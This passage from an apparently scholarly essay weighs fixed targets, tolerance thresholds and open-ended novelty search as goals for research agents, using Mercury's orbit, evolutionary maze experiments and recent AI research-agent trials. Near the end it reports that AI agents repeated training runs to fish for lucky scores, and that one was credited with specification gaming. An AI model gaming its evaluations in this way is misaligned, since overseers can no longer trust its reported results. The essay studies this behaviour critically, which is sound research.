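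Thornton, the theorist, finds this too easy. If the theory can give an agent any model, it becomes true by definition, because for any behaviour there is some set of expectations that makes it unsurprising. The psychologists Sun and Firestone (2020) make the same objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They also reject the reply that hunger would drive the animal out, since hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. An agent that wants only accurate predictions could stay in the room and starve, because it would predict its starvation correctly.

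In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply that the expectations have a definite source. They argue that agents hold optimistic predictions, such as expecting adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and then act to make them come true. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone answer with a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip and a thermostat fulfil all the body's expectations and people would still want to leave. They add that an optimistic prediction is just a prediction of what the agent wants, which could be a feast for one person and a day of solitary meditation for another, so the theory has reintroduced desires under a different name.

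Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give the reply most relevant to research in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent trying to keep its error low over a long future has to gather information now, even if its error rises for a while. In their mathematics, the goal itself produces a term that rewards expected information gain. Sun and Firestone object that the argument doesn't specify how long that future is (a day, a lifetime or the history of the species), and that terminally ill people still take the trips they always wanted to take.

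Seth and colleagues seem largely right about science, since researchers put up with confusion now to predict better later. But their argument works only if the agent will later have to predict unfamiliar things. An agent that can stay in the dark room forever, and is satisfied with any error below its threshold, has nothing to prepare for. Friston's reply helps a research agent only if its designer makes it expect to meet new things, which is a second goal on top of the threshold. The alternative is for someone else to choose the observations, as the PAC framework implicitly assumes.

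### Mercury and the width of the tolerance

Even if someone else chooses the observations, a wide tolerance for error can hide the one that matters. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slightly with each orbit. Seen from the Earth, it advances by 5,601 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) per century, according to *Relativity* (2023). *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) attributes about 5,026 of these to a slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis, which shifts the direction astronomers measure from, and about 532 to the pull of the other planets. Newton's theory cannot explain the remaining 43.

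Whether 43 arcseconds is a large error depends on what it is compared with. *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity* (2022) gives the advance, excluding the effect of the Earth's axis, as 574.10 ± 0.65 arcseconds.

| What the 43 arcseconds are compared with | Size, in arcseconds per century | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury's whole motion around the Sun | about 538 million | 0.000008% |
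| The advance as seen from the Earth | 5,601 | 0.8% |
| The advance without the effect of the Earth's axis | 574.1 | 7.5% |
| The uncertainty of the measurement | 0.65 | 66 times as large |

A researcher with a tolerance of 1% would have ignored the anomaly under either of the first two comparisons but investigated it under the third, although all the comparisons use the same observations and theory.

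The last row suggests that it is better to set the tolerance in multiples of the measurement's uncertainty, though this rule can also be too strict. *The Weak Field Approximation of General Relativity* lists a modern prediction, with Einstein's correction included, of 575.31, which misses the observed value by 1.9 times its uncertainty. With a tolerance of one uncertainty, this would count as a failure, but random error makes even a correct theory miss by more than one uncertainty about one time in three.

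Errors much smaller than 43 arcseconds can matter. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke and collaborators reported that the Sun was slightly flattened. As *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance* (2018) explains, the flattening would have accounted for 4 of the 43 arcseconds, leaving about 39. A rival theory of gravity, which Dicke had developed with Carl Brans, predicted that smaller figure. Later work favoured Einstein's theory. The dispute was over 0.7% of the 574 arcseconds, so both theories would have fallen within a tolerance of 1%, whichever comparison the researcher had chosen.

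The history also shows how hard it is to infer the cause of an error from the error signal alone. *Tests of General Relativity* (2017) records that Urbain Le Verrier found an unexplained 39 arcseconds in 1859 and that Simon Newcomb revised the figure to 43 in 1882. Le Verrier proposed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. This was reasonable because he had correctly predicted Neptune from similar discrepancies in Uranus's orbit, but nobody found Vulcan. Einstein was instead looking for a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity, and he used Mercury to filter his early attempts before he got the right value in 1915. The anomaly was an excellent test of a new theory, but it had not led anyone to a new theory in the 56 years since Le Verrier found it.

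### Rewarding improvement

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has spent decades on a different use of predictive error. His first curious machines, in 1990, earned a reward in proportion to their error, so they sought out whatever they predicted badly. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he calls it optimistic to have assumed that a predictor with a high error would improve. A television showing random static defeats such a machine, which keeps watching because the static never becomes predictable.

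Static also traps a regulator, though in a different way. Suppose a researcher tolerates an error of 0.1 and can study a clock (error 0), static (0.5) or birdsong (0.4, which would fall to 0.3 after a week's work). Under this threshold the researcher sensibly leaves the clock alone, but static and birdsong are treated alike because both errors exceed 0.1. Work on the static will never end, because its error will never fall to 0.1.

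Schmidhuber's later machines earn a reward for improvement:

reward = error of the old model − error of the new model

On these figures, a week on birdsong earns 0.1 and a week on either of the others earns nothing. The errors have to come from comparable observations. Otherwise, an agent that turned from the static to the clock would seem to have improved by 0.5 without learning anything. *Computational Curiosity* (2015) describes a variant that deals with this by comparing errors between similar situations, rather than successive ones as the original did.

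The more general form of this reward is compression progress, the number of bits a new model saves in describing all the data so far, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself. Better prediction allows better compression because a description can leave out whatever its reader can predict.

This reward is bounded on any one subject. The improvements add up to the first error minus the last, so the total reward from birdsong can't exceed 0.4. The goal is unbounded because the agent may go on to new subjects. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), the agent chooses the actions with the greatest expected compression progress over the rest of its life, which is maximisation. But this rule also determines when to leave a subject, which a fixed threshold handles badly. Van de Cruys and his co-authors also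 turn to improvement in their reply on the dark room, arguing that agents prefer places where they expect their error to fall.

The drawback is that an agent learns how much progress a subject offered only after studying it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They consider how the shortest known description of some data shrinks as a computer searches longer, and prove that the expected further progress falls exponentially with the time since the last improvement. How fast it falls depends on what one assumes about where the data came from. Tests on three simple kinds of universal computer agreed with the theory.

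This suggests a stopping rule that needs no target, in which a researcher leaves a subject after going long enough without progress. The rule is attractive, but Mercury's orbit is a reason not to trust it too far. By 1910 the anomaly in the orbit had resisted explanation for half a century, and a researcher might have concluded that the chance of progress was tiny. The comparison is loose, because the theorem covers only computing time spent on fixed data, whereas Einstein made progress on Mercury after working on other things.

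### Open-endedness in symbols

A definition by researchers at Google DeepMind allows a direct comparison between a threshold and open-ended search. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) describes a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as a laboratory publishing papers, and an observer who tries to predict them, such as a research student elsewhere. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, the error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for its expected value.

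The system is novel if a less predictable artifact always lies further ahead:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the past always improves the prediction:

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Television static is not novel in this sense, because once the observer has learned its statistics, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not learnable, since the old channels don't help the observer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues describe learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion, a minimum standard that candidates must meet in some evolutionary algorithms.

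The definition of open-endedness depends on the observer and on how long they watch. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world and stops producing new abilities after about a month of training. They call it open-ended with a time horizon of a month.

The definition compares errors only with one another, without specifying how large an error has to be. Two hypothetical cases show how much this matters to a regulator.

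In the first illustration the expected loss is

E[ℓ(t, T)] = ε(1 − 2^(−(T − t)))

With ε = 0.05, the expected error is 0.025 one step ahead, 0.0375 two steps ahead and 0.04995 ten steps ahead. The error rises with each step into the future, so the system is novel, and falls as the observer sees more, so the system is learnable. The system is therefore open-ended, but the error never reaches 0.05. A regulator with that tolerance could keep its first model forever and would have no reason to learn more, even though it could.

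That may be fine if an error of ε really is too small to matter, since an agent that updates its model at every step is working hard just to reduce an error of just under 0.05 to 0.025. But someone who had set the tolerance at 1% of Mercury's advance as seen from the Earth would also have considered the 43 arcseconds too small to matter.

In the second illustration the error grows steadily with the age of the model:

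E[ℓ(t, T)] = 0.01(T − t)

This system is open-ended too. Suppose the observer must keep the error at or below 0.05. After each update, the model stays within that limit for five artifacts and exceeds it on the sixth, so the observer has to update it at least every five steps, forever. Over 1,000 steps, that is 200 updates. An observer maximising accuracy would update 1,000 times and hold the error at 0.01.

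The goal is bounded because at any moment the observer can be in a state where nothing further is worth doing, but the work never ends because the world keeps moving the observer out of that state. A thermostat in a cold climate likewise runs the heating every winter without raising its target temperature. For anyone worried about an agent that gathers resources, this is still an improvement on open-ended maximisation, as the work continues at a steady rate if each update takes about the same resources. But later artifacts may need a larger set of hypotheses to describe them. In that case, under the sample bound, each update will need more examples, and resource use will rise even though the tolerance stays the same.

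### What a good regulator has to know

The second case suggests that a regulator in a changing world has to keep learning, whether or not it values knowledge. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby tried to prove something like this in their 1970 paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Friston cites the paper in the dark-room conversation to support his view. If its claim held without exceptions, a threshold would be enough to produce science, since nobody could keep errors down in a complicated world without a good theory of it.

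The theorem is narrower than its title. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, the theorem covers only the simplest of the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. Each of these must be a simplified image of the system, which in effect means it has one fixed response to each state of the system. Varying the response would either make the outcome less predictable or add needless complexity. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the full state of the system and that nothing happens by chance. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

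*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) offers a replacement for the original theorem, which covers only regulators without needless complexity. An observer picks a set of good states, such as room temperatures from 19 to 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its surroundings remain in good states indefinitely. The paper proves that an observer can then always interpret the agent as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates in response to sensor input. This holds even if the agent can't observe its whole environment. But the beliefs depend partly on how the observer describes the agent, and they can be trivial.

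In the first illustration, trivial beliefs are enough, because a model that never changes keeps the error below 0.05. In the second, an unchanging model fails after five steps, and anything that succeeds has to keep taking in information. How much a regulator learns therefore depends on what disturbs the quantity it regulates. Nineteenth-century navigators kept ships on course with tables based on Newton's theory, and the discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit gave them no reason to want a better theory. Satellite navigation needs Einstein's theory, because without corrections for relativity its position errors would grow by several kilometres a day. If science had existed only to keep navigation errors small, it would have had no use for general relativity before satellite navigation.

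## Experiments with search algorithms that ignore the goal

Experiments with evolutionary algorithms suggest that pursuing a target directly can fail badly, even when reaching it is the only aim. The same may be true for someone who wants a better theory for its own sake.

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, makes randomly altered copies of the best, and repeats. The score usually measures how close a candidate is to the goal. That works poorly on deceptive problems, where getting closer by the chosen measure leads to a dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people try to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. The push is a stepping stone, an intermediate result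 that makes a later one reachable but often doesn't resemble it.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, novelty search, drops the measure of closeness and scores each candidate by how far its behaviour differs from what came before. The experimenter first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it ended up. The algorithm compares this description with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier candidates, and works out how empty the surrounding region is:

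ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is most like that of x, and dist is the difference between two descriptions. In the maze, dist was the squared distance between two end positions. Suppose k is 3 and a robot stops 3, 4 and 5 units from its nearest neighbours. Its score, or sparseness, is (9 + 16 + 25)/3, or 16.7. A second robot in a crowded corner, with neighbours 1, 1 and 2 units away, scores 2. The first robot is more likely to have offspring, regardless of which is nearer the exit.

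A candidate whose sparseness exceeds a threshold, ρ_min, enters the archive. Without the archive, the search could drift back to places it had left and be rewarded for them again. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen explain in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* that the threshold adjusts itself. It rises if more than a set number of candidates entered over the last few generations, and falls if none did. The original algorithm therefore contains a small regulator, with a tolerance band, that keeps the archive growing at a steady rate. This regulator proved dispensable in their tests, where an archive of randomly chosen candidates generally worked better, and a version with no archive and k = 5 solved about as many mazes as the best versions that had one.

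### Mazes and a walking robot

In their main test, Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to drive a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and a kind of compass that pointed towards the goal. The goal-directed and novelty versions both used NEAT, a method that starts with very small networks and gradually adds connections, and differed only in how they scored networks. In the goal-directed version, a network's score was a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out. As a control, some runs assigned scores at random. A run succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

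| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | no runs |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations (each one robot's attempt), while goal-directed search needed 56,334. The hard maze had dead ends that ran close to the goal, so a robot had to move well away from the goal before it could reach it. Scoring robots by their distance to the goal worked no better there than scoring them at random. Novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded.

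Lehman and Stanley also tried describing a robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal, so that a robot scored highly for stopping at a distance where few others had stopped. This solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, which they compare with four for goal-directed search (they report three elsewhere in the paper). Rewarding robots for varying their distance from the goal therefore worked better than rewarding them for reducing it. It still worked far less well than describing behaviour by the robot's full position, probably because two robots on opposite sides of the goal can be equally far from it and so be treated as behaving identically.

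Novelty search rarely succeeded once the maze's outer walls were removed. It solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search guided by the goal, a difference that is not statistically significant. A robot could earn a high novelty score by heading into the empty space outside in a slightly new direction, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search's impressive result on the hard maze therefore depends on a space that allows few new behaviours that aren't also useful.

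In the other, harder experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and its network could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for goal-directed search. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from goal-directed search travelled 6.8. When the search rewards distance, a robot can score quite well at first by falling forwards, and more than 40% of the goal-directed runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Once novelty search has found a few ways of falling over, staying upright becomes the easiest way for a robot to do something new.

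The maze task had a bounded goal, with a tolerance band of five units, because a robot could do no better than reach the end. Walking was a maximisation task, in which going farther was always better. Pursuing the goal directly did worse than ignoring it in both tasks, which fits the suspicion that arguments against planning count against both regulators and maximisers.

Novelty search has elements of both maximisation and regulation. Lehman and Stanley write that it explicitly maximises novelty, which they say distinguishes it from a random walk, although what counts as novel keeps changing. The maze runs also had a fixed target. The algorithm checked whether each robot had reached the goal and stopped when one had, or after 250,000 evaluations, but the goal did not affect which robots reproduced.

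A fixed target can therefore serve as a stopping rule without guiding the search. A research programme could in principle do the same, using a finite list of questions to decide when the work is over and something more like curiosity to decide what to try next. The drawback is that nobody knows how long this will take. On the medium maze, the standard deviation was 20,447 evaluations, more than the average. Anyone concerned about resources would also want a cap on the length of the search, as Lehman and Stanley had.

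### Breeding pictures

The website Picbreeder let people breed pictures. It showed a visitor 15 pictures, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions, and the visitor picked the most appealing as parents of the next 15. Anyone could continue from a picture someone else had published. By May 2012 visitors had published more than 8,000 pictures, including recognisable butterflies, cars and faces. *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* (Woolley, 2012) traces a picture of a skull back through 74 generations, to ancestors that look like a dish, a doughnut and a crescent, and whoever chose the crescent could not have been aiming for a skull.

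Woolley and Stanley then set six Picbreeder pictures as targets for the algorithm that had produced them. They replaced the visitor with a formula that selected parents by how closely they matched the target. They ran the algorithm 20 times on each target and gave up on a run after 30,000 generations.

| Target | Successful runs, of 20 | Average generations when successful | Generations on Picbreeder |
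| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 |

Even the successful attempts to re-evolve the crescent were clumsy, with an average of 26 connections between functions, compared with 7 in the original. Woolley's explanation is that rewarding resemblance favours small patches, each of which makes one part of the picture look a little more like the target and adds some structure.

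Woolley tested whether the formula for comparing pictures was at fault by fixing the structure of the network in advance, so that the algorithm only had to tune five connections. With that change, 19 of 20 runs reached the simple pattern, which suggests that the formula was not the problem. He also argues that a better formula would have made the search less successful. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made the algorithm more likely to reject them.

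A bigger problem is that the experiment has no comparison. Nobody showed that Picbreeder's visitors could find the skull again either, and Woolley calls it virtually impossible to re-evolve from scratch, even for a person. Suppose a search always ends at one of a million interesting pictures, each equally likely. It would always find something interesting, but it would find any particular picture only once in a million attempts on average. A target picked from lucky finds will be hard to reach whether or not aiming at a target hinders the search. The hard maze is better evidence, because there novelty search reached the goal that goal-directed search kept missing.

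Woolley replies that reproducing one particular picture may be the wrong test, and that Picbreeder's real achievement is to keep producing good ones. That seems fair, but it is a different claim. It supports open-ended search for anyone who would be happy with any of many discoveries, but not for someone who needs a vaccine for a particular disease.

### The argument against ambitious targets

Stanley and Lehman built a general argument on these results in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). It runs roughly as follows:

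1. A searcher can reach a distant result only by way of stepping stones.
2. The stepping stones to an ambitious result usually don't resemble it.
3. A measure of progress towards a target rewards whatever resembles the target.
4. So a searcher who follows such a measure will pass over the stepping stones that matter, and will do better to collect whatever is new and interesting.

One of the book's examples is the vacuum tube. Early electronic computers relied on vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were working on other things. A nineteenth-century inventor who set out to build a computer would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes.

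In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) write, "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." They limit the claim to ambitious objectives and accept that goal-directed search succeeds on easier problems. The Hubble Key Project's target of 10% error was modest in this sense, however hard the work, because its planners could name the steps in advance and say how much each would contribute to the error. The argument applies to goals where some of the steps are unknown.

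Lehman and Stanley extend the argument from algorithms to mathematics, art and technology, which they say keep innovating because they have no single final goal. They argue that if such a field had one, either the goal would be deceptive and progress would halt, or the goal would not be deceptive and innovation would cease once the field had met it. They consider both outcomes bad. For anyone who wants a research agent that stops, however, only the deceptive case is a failure, because a bounded goal is meant to end the search once it is met.

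They also readily allow for goals at a lower level. On their account, human culture advances through luck and through many people pursuing different and often conflicting goals. Picbreeder worked the same way, since some visitors arrived with a picture in mind but the site as a whole had no target. This is compatible with a science in which every project has a stated goal, provided the projects are varied enough and somebody is free to build on whatever they produce.

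### Does any of this carry over to science?

It is a long step from experiments in mazes to conclusions about laboratories, partly because deception comes from the measure of progress rather than from the goal. Suppose one robot sits in a dead end 10 units from the goal in a straight line but 300 units by the shortest route it can drive, and another is 100 units away in a straight line and 120 by the shortest route. Straight-line distance ranks the first robot ahead, while driving distance correctly ranks the second ahead. *Quality Diversity* (2016), which compares 15 search methods on several mazes, calculates this driving distance but uses it only to score the results afterwards. The algorithms had no access to it, because it would have led any of them straight to the goal.

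Calculating the driving distance to a place requires a map, and Lehman and Stanley would say that nobody has a map of the route to an ambitious discovery. But scientists can often work out part of the route by reasoning about which result would make another possible, as a person can work out how to escape a finger trap. The networks in these experiments couldn't reason this way, because they changed only by random mutation. Determining how often scientists' own measures of progress are misleading therefore requires evidence from the record of human research.

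The search for Vulcan looks like the kind of dead end that traps goal-directed search. A planet of the right size would have removed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but nobody found one. Einstein used the orbit much as novelty search uses the goal of the maze, to test theories he had reached by another route. But he had a target of his own and wasn't looking for novelty in general.

Novelty search also depends heavily on the behaviour description, which can bring knowledge of the goal back into the search. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* points out that choosing the description takes prior knowledge of the task. In *Quality Diversity*, the description was the robot's final position in some runs and the direction it mostly faced during each fifth of its run in others. On the two harder mazes, every method that relied on direction alone made significantly less progress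 than plain goal-directed search, while every method that included the final position made significantly more. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues, 2020) gives the reason in a related case, which is that a robot can face every possible way by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze.

So scientists who are told to ignore the goal and look for something new also need to know what counts as new. A laboratory could run a million chemical reactions that nobody has run before and learn almost nothing. In the search of the Hubble archive, two astronomers judged what counted as new by their sense of what looked odd. A system without such a sense would be like the robot outside the maze.

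*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* clarifies the algorithm's limits by arguing that in the long run it behaves like a uniform random search of the space of behaviours, covering every region equally. Such even coverage is still useful, because an experimenter can alter a robot's network directly but not its behaviour, and random changes to the network mostly produce the same few behaviours.

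Still, uniform sampling is slow when solutions are rare. If a fraction p of all behaviours would solve the problem, it takes 1/p tries on average to find one. Suppose a solution has to get several independent features right, and a tenth of the possible values will work for each. With two features, that takes an average of 100 tries, and with six it takes a million. A maze in which only the final position matters needs relatively few tries, but most scientific problems presumably need many more.

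Lehman and Stanley, however, found that novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly when they described each robot by 200 positions along its path, which takes 400 numbers instead of two. They explain that NEAT tries simple networks first, and that these produce only a small and fairly orderly part of all the possible paths. The result about uniform sampling holds in the long run, and a search can succeed well before then. But their explanation also implies that novelty search succeeded partly because the experimenters built in a preference for simplicity.

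Doncieux and colleagues make what is probably the best case for even coverage. They argue that if nobody knows which part of the space will matter later, the best preparation is to be able to reach all of it with about equal ease. They found that novelty search keeps favouring candidates whose altered copies behave in varied ways, even after the search has reached the edges of the space. This is a good argument for exploring before anyone knows the question, but it gets weaker with every clue about where the answer lies.

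Combining novelty with the goal should therefore beat novelty alone, at least where the goal offers some information, and mostly it does. Gomes and colleagues compared six ways of scoring candidates over six mazes that varied in how deceptive they were and in how much of the space was irrelevant. The two most successful were an equal-weight sum of novelty and closeness to the goal, and a method that treats them as separate objectives and keeps candidates that trade one off against the other. Both solved significantly more mazes than novelty or closeness to the goal alone. A sum in which novelty made up three quarters of the weight did little better than novelty alone. According to *Evolutionary Policy Transfer and Search Methods for Boosting Behavior Quality*, neither pure approach performs well in tasks for teams of robots, and hybrids do better.

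The evidence is mixed. Lehman and Stanley report a replication of their maze experiment in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, and the only benefit of adding the goal was more exact solutions. *Quality Diversity* tested a hybrid in which each robot competes on closeness to the goal only with the 20 robots that behave most like it. A robot that takes an unusual route therefore doesn't lose to one in a dead end next to the goal. This hybrid did as well as pure novelty search on the harder mazes, and possibly better on the hardest.

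These results are consistent with *Abandoning Objectives*, in which Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" and suggest using it to find rough solutions and a goal to refine them. But the hybrids are evidence against the stronger advice that people sometimes take from the book, to give up targets altogether. A target seems to do most harm when it is the only criterion for what survives.

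### Pass marks inside open-ended search

Some open-ended search algorithms use a form of regulation called a minimal criterion. A candidate must meet the criterion to be kept, but earns no extra reward for exceeding it. Lehman and Stanley took the idea from nature, where an organism has to survive long enough to reproduce but can otherwise live in almost any way. They suggest seeing evolution as a process that finds many different ways of doing the same thing.

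In minimal criteria novelty search, the score becomes

score = ρ(x), if x meets the criterion

score = 0, otherwise

When a maze has no outer walls, a pass mark can confine the search, because a robot that wanders off into empty space fails and gets no credit for novelty. In two maze experiments, novelty search with a pass mark found solutions more consistently than either novelty search alone or goal-directed search. However, someone has to devise a suitable pass mark, and if no candidate meets it at the start, every candidate scores zero and the search can't choose between them. The experimenter may then have to supply a first candidate that passes.

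One attempt to get round this lets the pass mark rise with the population. Gomes and colleagues set it at the median closeness to the goal in each generation, so that about half the robots always passed. Overall, this solved no more mazes than plain novelty search. It did better on the mildly deceptive mazes but worse on the highly deceptive ones, because a pass mark that rises as the population gets closer to the goal rejects robots that have to move away from it. This resembles a setpoint that tightens after every success, which in the long run works like maximisation, and here it had the same weakness.

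*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) dropped the novelty score and evolved mazes and robots side by side. A robot passed if it solved a maze, and a maze passed if some robot could solve it. The algorithm didn't describe behaviour either, yet a single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes and robots that could solve them. This suggests that a drive for novelty isn't essential, and that two populations with pass marks can supply each other with new problems.

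POET, an algorithm from 2019, evolves obstacle courses for simulated walkers. It admits a new course only if the walkers' score on it falls within a fixed tolerance band, which rules out courses that are far too hard or too easy for them. Within each course, though, POET trains its walker to get the highest score it can. It also moves walkers between courses, and the skills they learned elsewhere let them handle courses on which training from scratch had failed. POET therefore regulates which problems it takes on but maximises performance on each one, which is close to the reverse of what a cautious person might want from an AI scientist.

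Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, gave the pass mark a more general role. They proposed four conditions that a simulated world must meet if evolution in it is to go on producing new things:

1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting it.
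3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Nothing in principle may limit how large and complex individuals can become.

In the test world Chromaria, each coloured creature has to find a suitable place to settle before it can reproduce. At first only the world's coloured borders are suitable, but creatures that have settled become places where others can settle, so the number of ways to meet this requirement keeps growing.

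The minimal criterion must be neither too strict nor too lenient. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) contrast the orderly divergence they wanted with what happens when the criterion is extremely strict or effectively absent. They add that designers can easily overlook the effect of strictness when the criterion is only implicit in the rules of a world.

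The first condition is encouraging for bounded research goals. A pass mark is a one-sided tolerance band like the Key Project's. If Soros and Stanley are right, a system can keep discovering things indefinitely even though each of its members only has to be good enough, and the same might be true of a science made up of bounded projects.

The fourth condition is much harder to reconcile with bounded goals. It requires that the size and complexity of individuals in an evolving world have no limit, whereas anyone who favours bounded goals because they fear an agent that gathers ever more resources wants such a limit. A science might meet the condition if its theories grew while its laboratories did not, but these experiments do not show that one can grow without the other. A pass mark for individuals also does not make the system as a whole stop. Chromaria has no finished state, and its designers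 would have counted one as a failure.

More recent work has not settled on pass marks. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) returns to maximising scores, but uses several at once. Lenia is a smooth version of Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules, and it produces moving patterns that look like microbes. The algorithm ranks these patterns against one another on several measures and keeps those that strike different balances between them. This produced a diverse population, which the authors say "may enable sustained innovation". When the measures conflict, a pattern that does poorly on one can survive by doing well on another, so no single measure can rule out every stepping stone.

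## Experiments with AI research agents under fixed, changing and absent objectives

AI research agents use large language models (LLMs), which produce text and computer code, to plan an experiment, run it and reconsider the plan. Unlike the robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, they might work out that reaching a goal can require first moving away from it. If deceptive objectives trap only blind search, these agents should cope well with a fixed objective. Recent experiments have given agents a score to raise, a goal whose measures they may rewrite, or a question with no score. The experiments use different tasks and models, so comparisons between them are rough.

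### A score to raise

In October 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested whether agents with a clear measure of success could match a recent human discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. The human method they had to match teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes, and neither agent had seen the paper that introduced it. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong baseline, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

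Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs to get higher scores by chance, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of ten runs will on average be 1.54σ above the method's true score.

Replacing the maximised score with a pass mark would not have prevented this. If the mark is 1.5σ above the useless method's true score, a single run passes about 7% of the time, but at least one run in 20 passes about 75% of the time. With either kind of goal, someone has to repeat the test on new runs that the agent did not select.

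The poor results may not be due only to the fixed target, since the agents clearly had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them. Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method but still fell short of the original, and Fable 5.1 gave up on it after several negative experiments. The objective may have been deceptive in Fable's case, since a method can score badly until every part of it works.

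Agents have done better where they can raise a score in small steps. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test in which agents had to speed up the training of an image classifier while keeping its accuracy at 94%, so accuracy had a fixed target and speed was to be maximised. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the existing record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 did, although the post's title also attributes specification gaming to it, which means meeting the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined a similar contest to train a small language model quickly. Four records from late 2025 and early 2026 are each credited to a person and an AI agent, but METR called the agents' contributions relatively shallow. For instance, one agent merged two steps of a calculation, and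 another improved how the program read memory.

*ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why following a score can leave a search stuck on small edits. It studies systems in which an LLM keeps rewriting programs and an evaluator scores each one. Suppose all the best programs so far share a certain starting layout and refinement step. If the search never tries one without the other, there is no way to tell from the scores which one helps. Suppose also that the best program depends on whether the layout or the step helps, and that in each case it beats every other program by at least Δ. The paper proves that in at least one of the two cases, the search's final program will on average fall short of the best by at least Δ/2, however many programs it tries.

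A search gets into this position by concentrating on its highest-scoring programs. *ExpEvolve* reserves part of every round for random exploration and, when progress stalls, pushes the LLM towards ideas that those programs don't use. On 11 mathematical tasks, this improved the final results in most settings and needed up to five times fewer evaluations. An explicit evaluator scored every program, although Chen and colleagues call the tasks open-ended. Their result therefore fits the novelty hybrids better than the stronger advice to abandon targets, because the method changed only how the system searched for the same target.

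### Agents that rewrite their own measures

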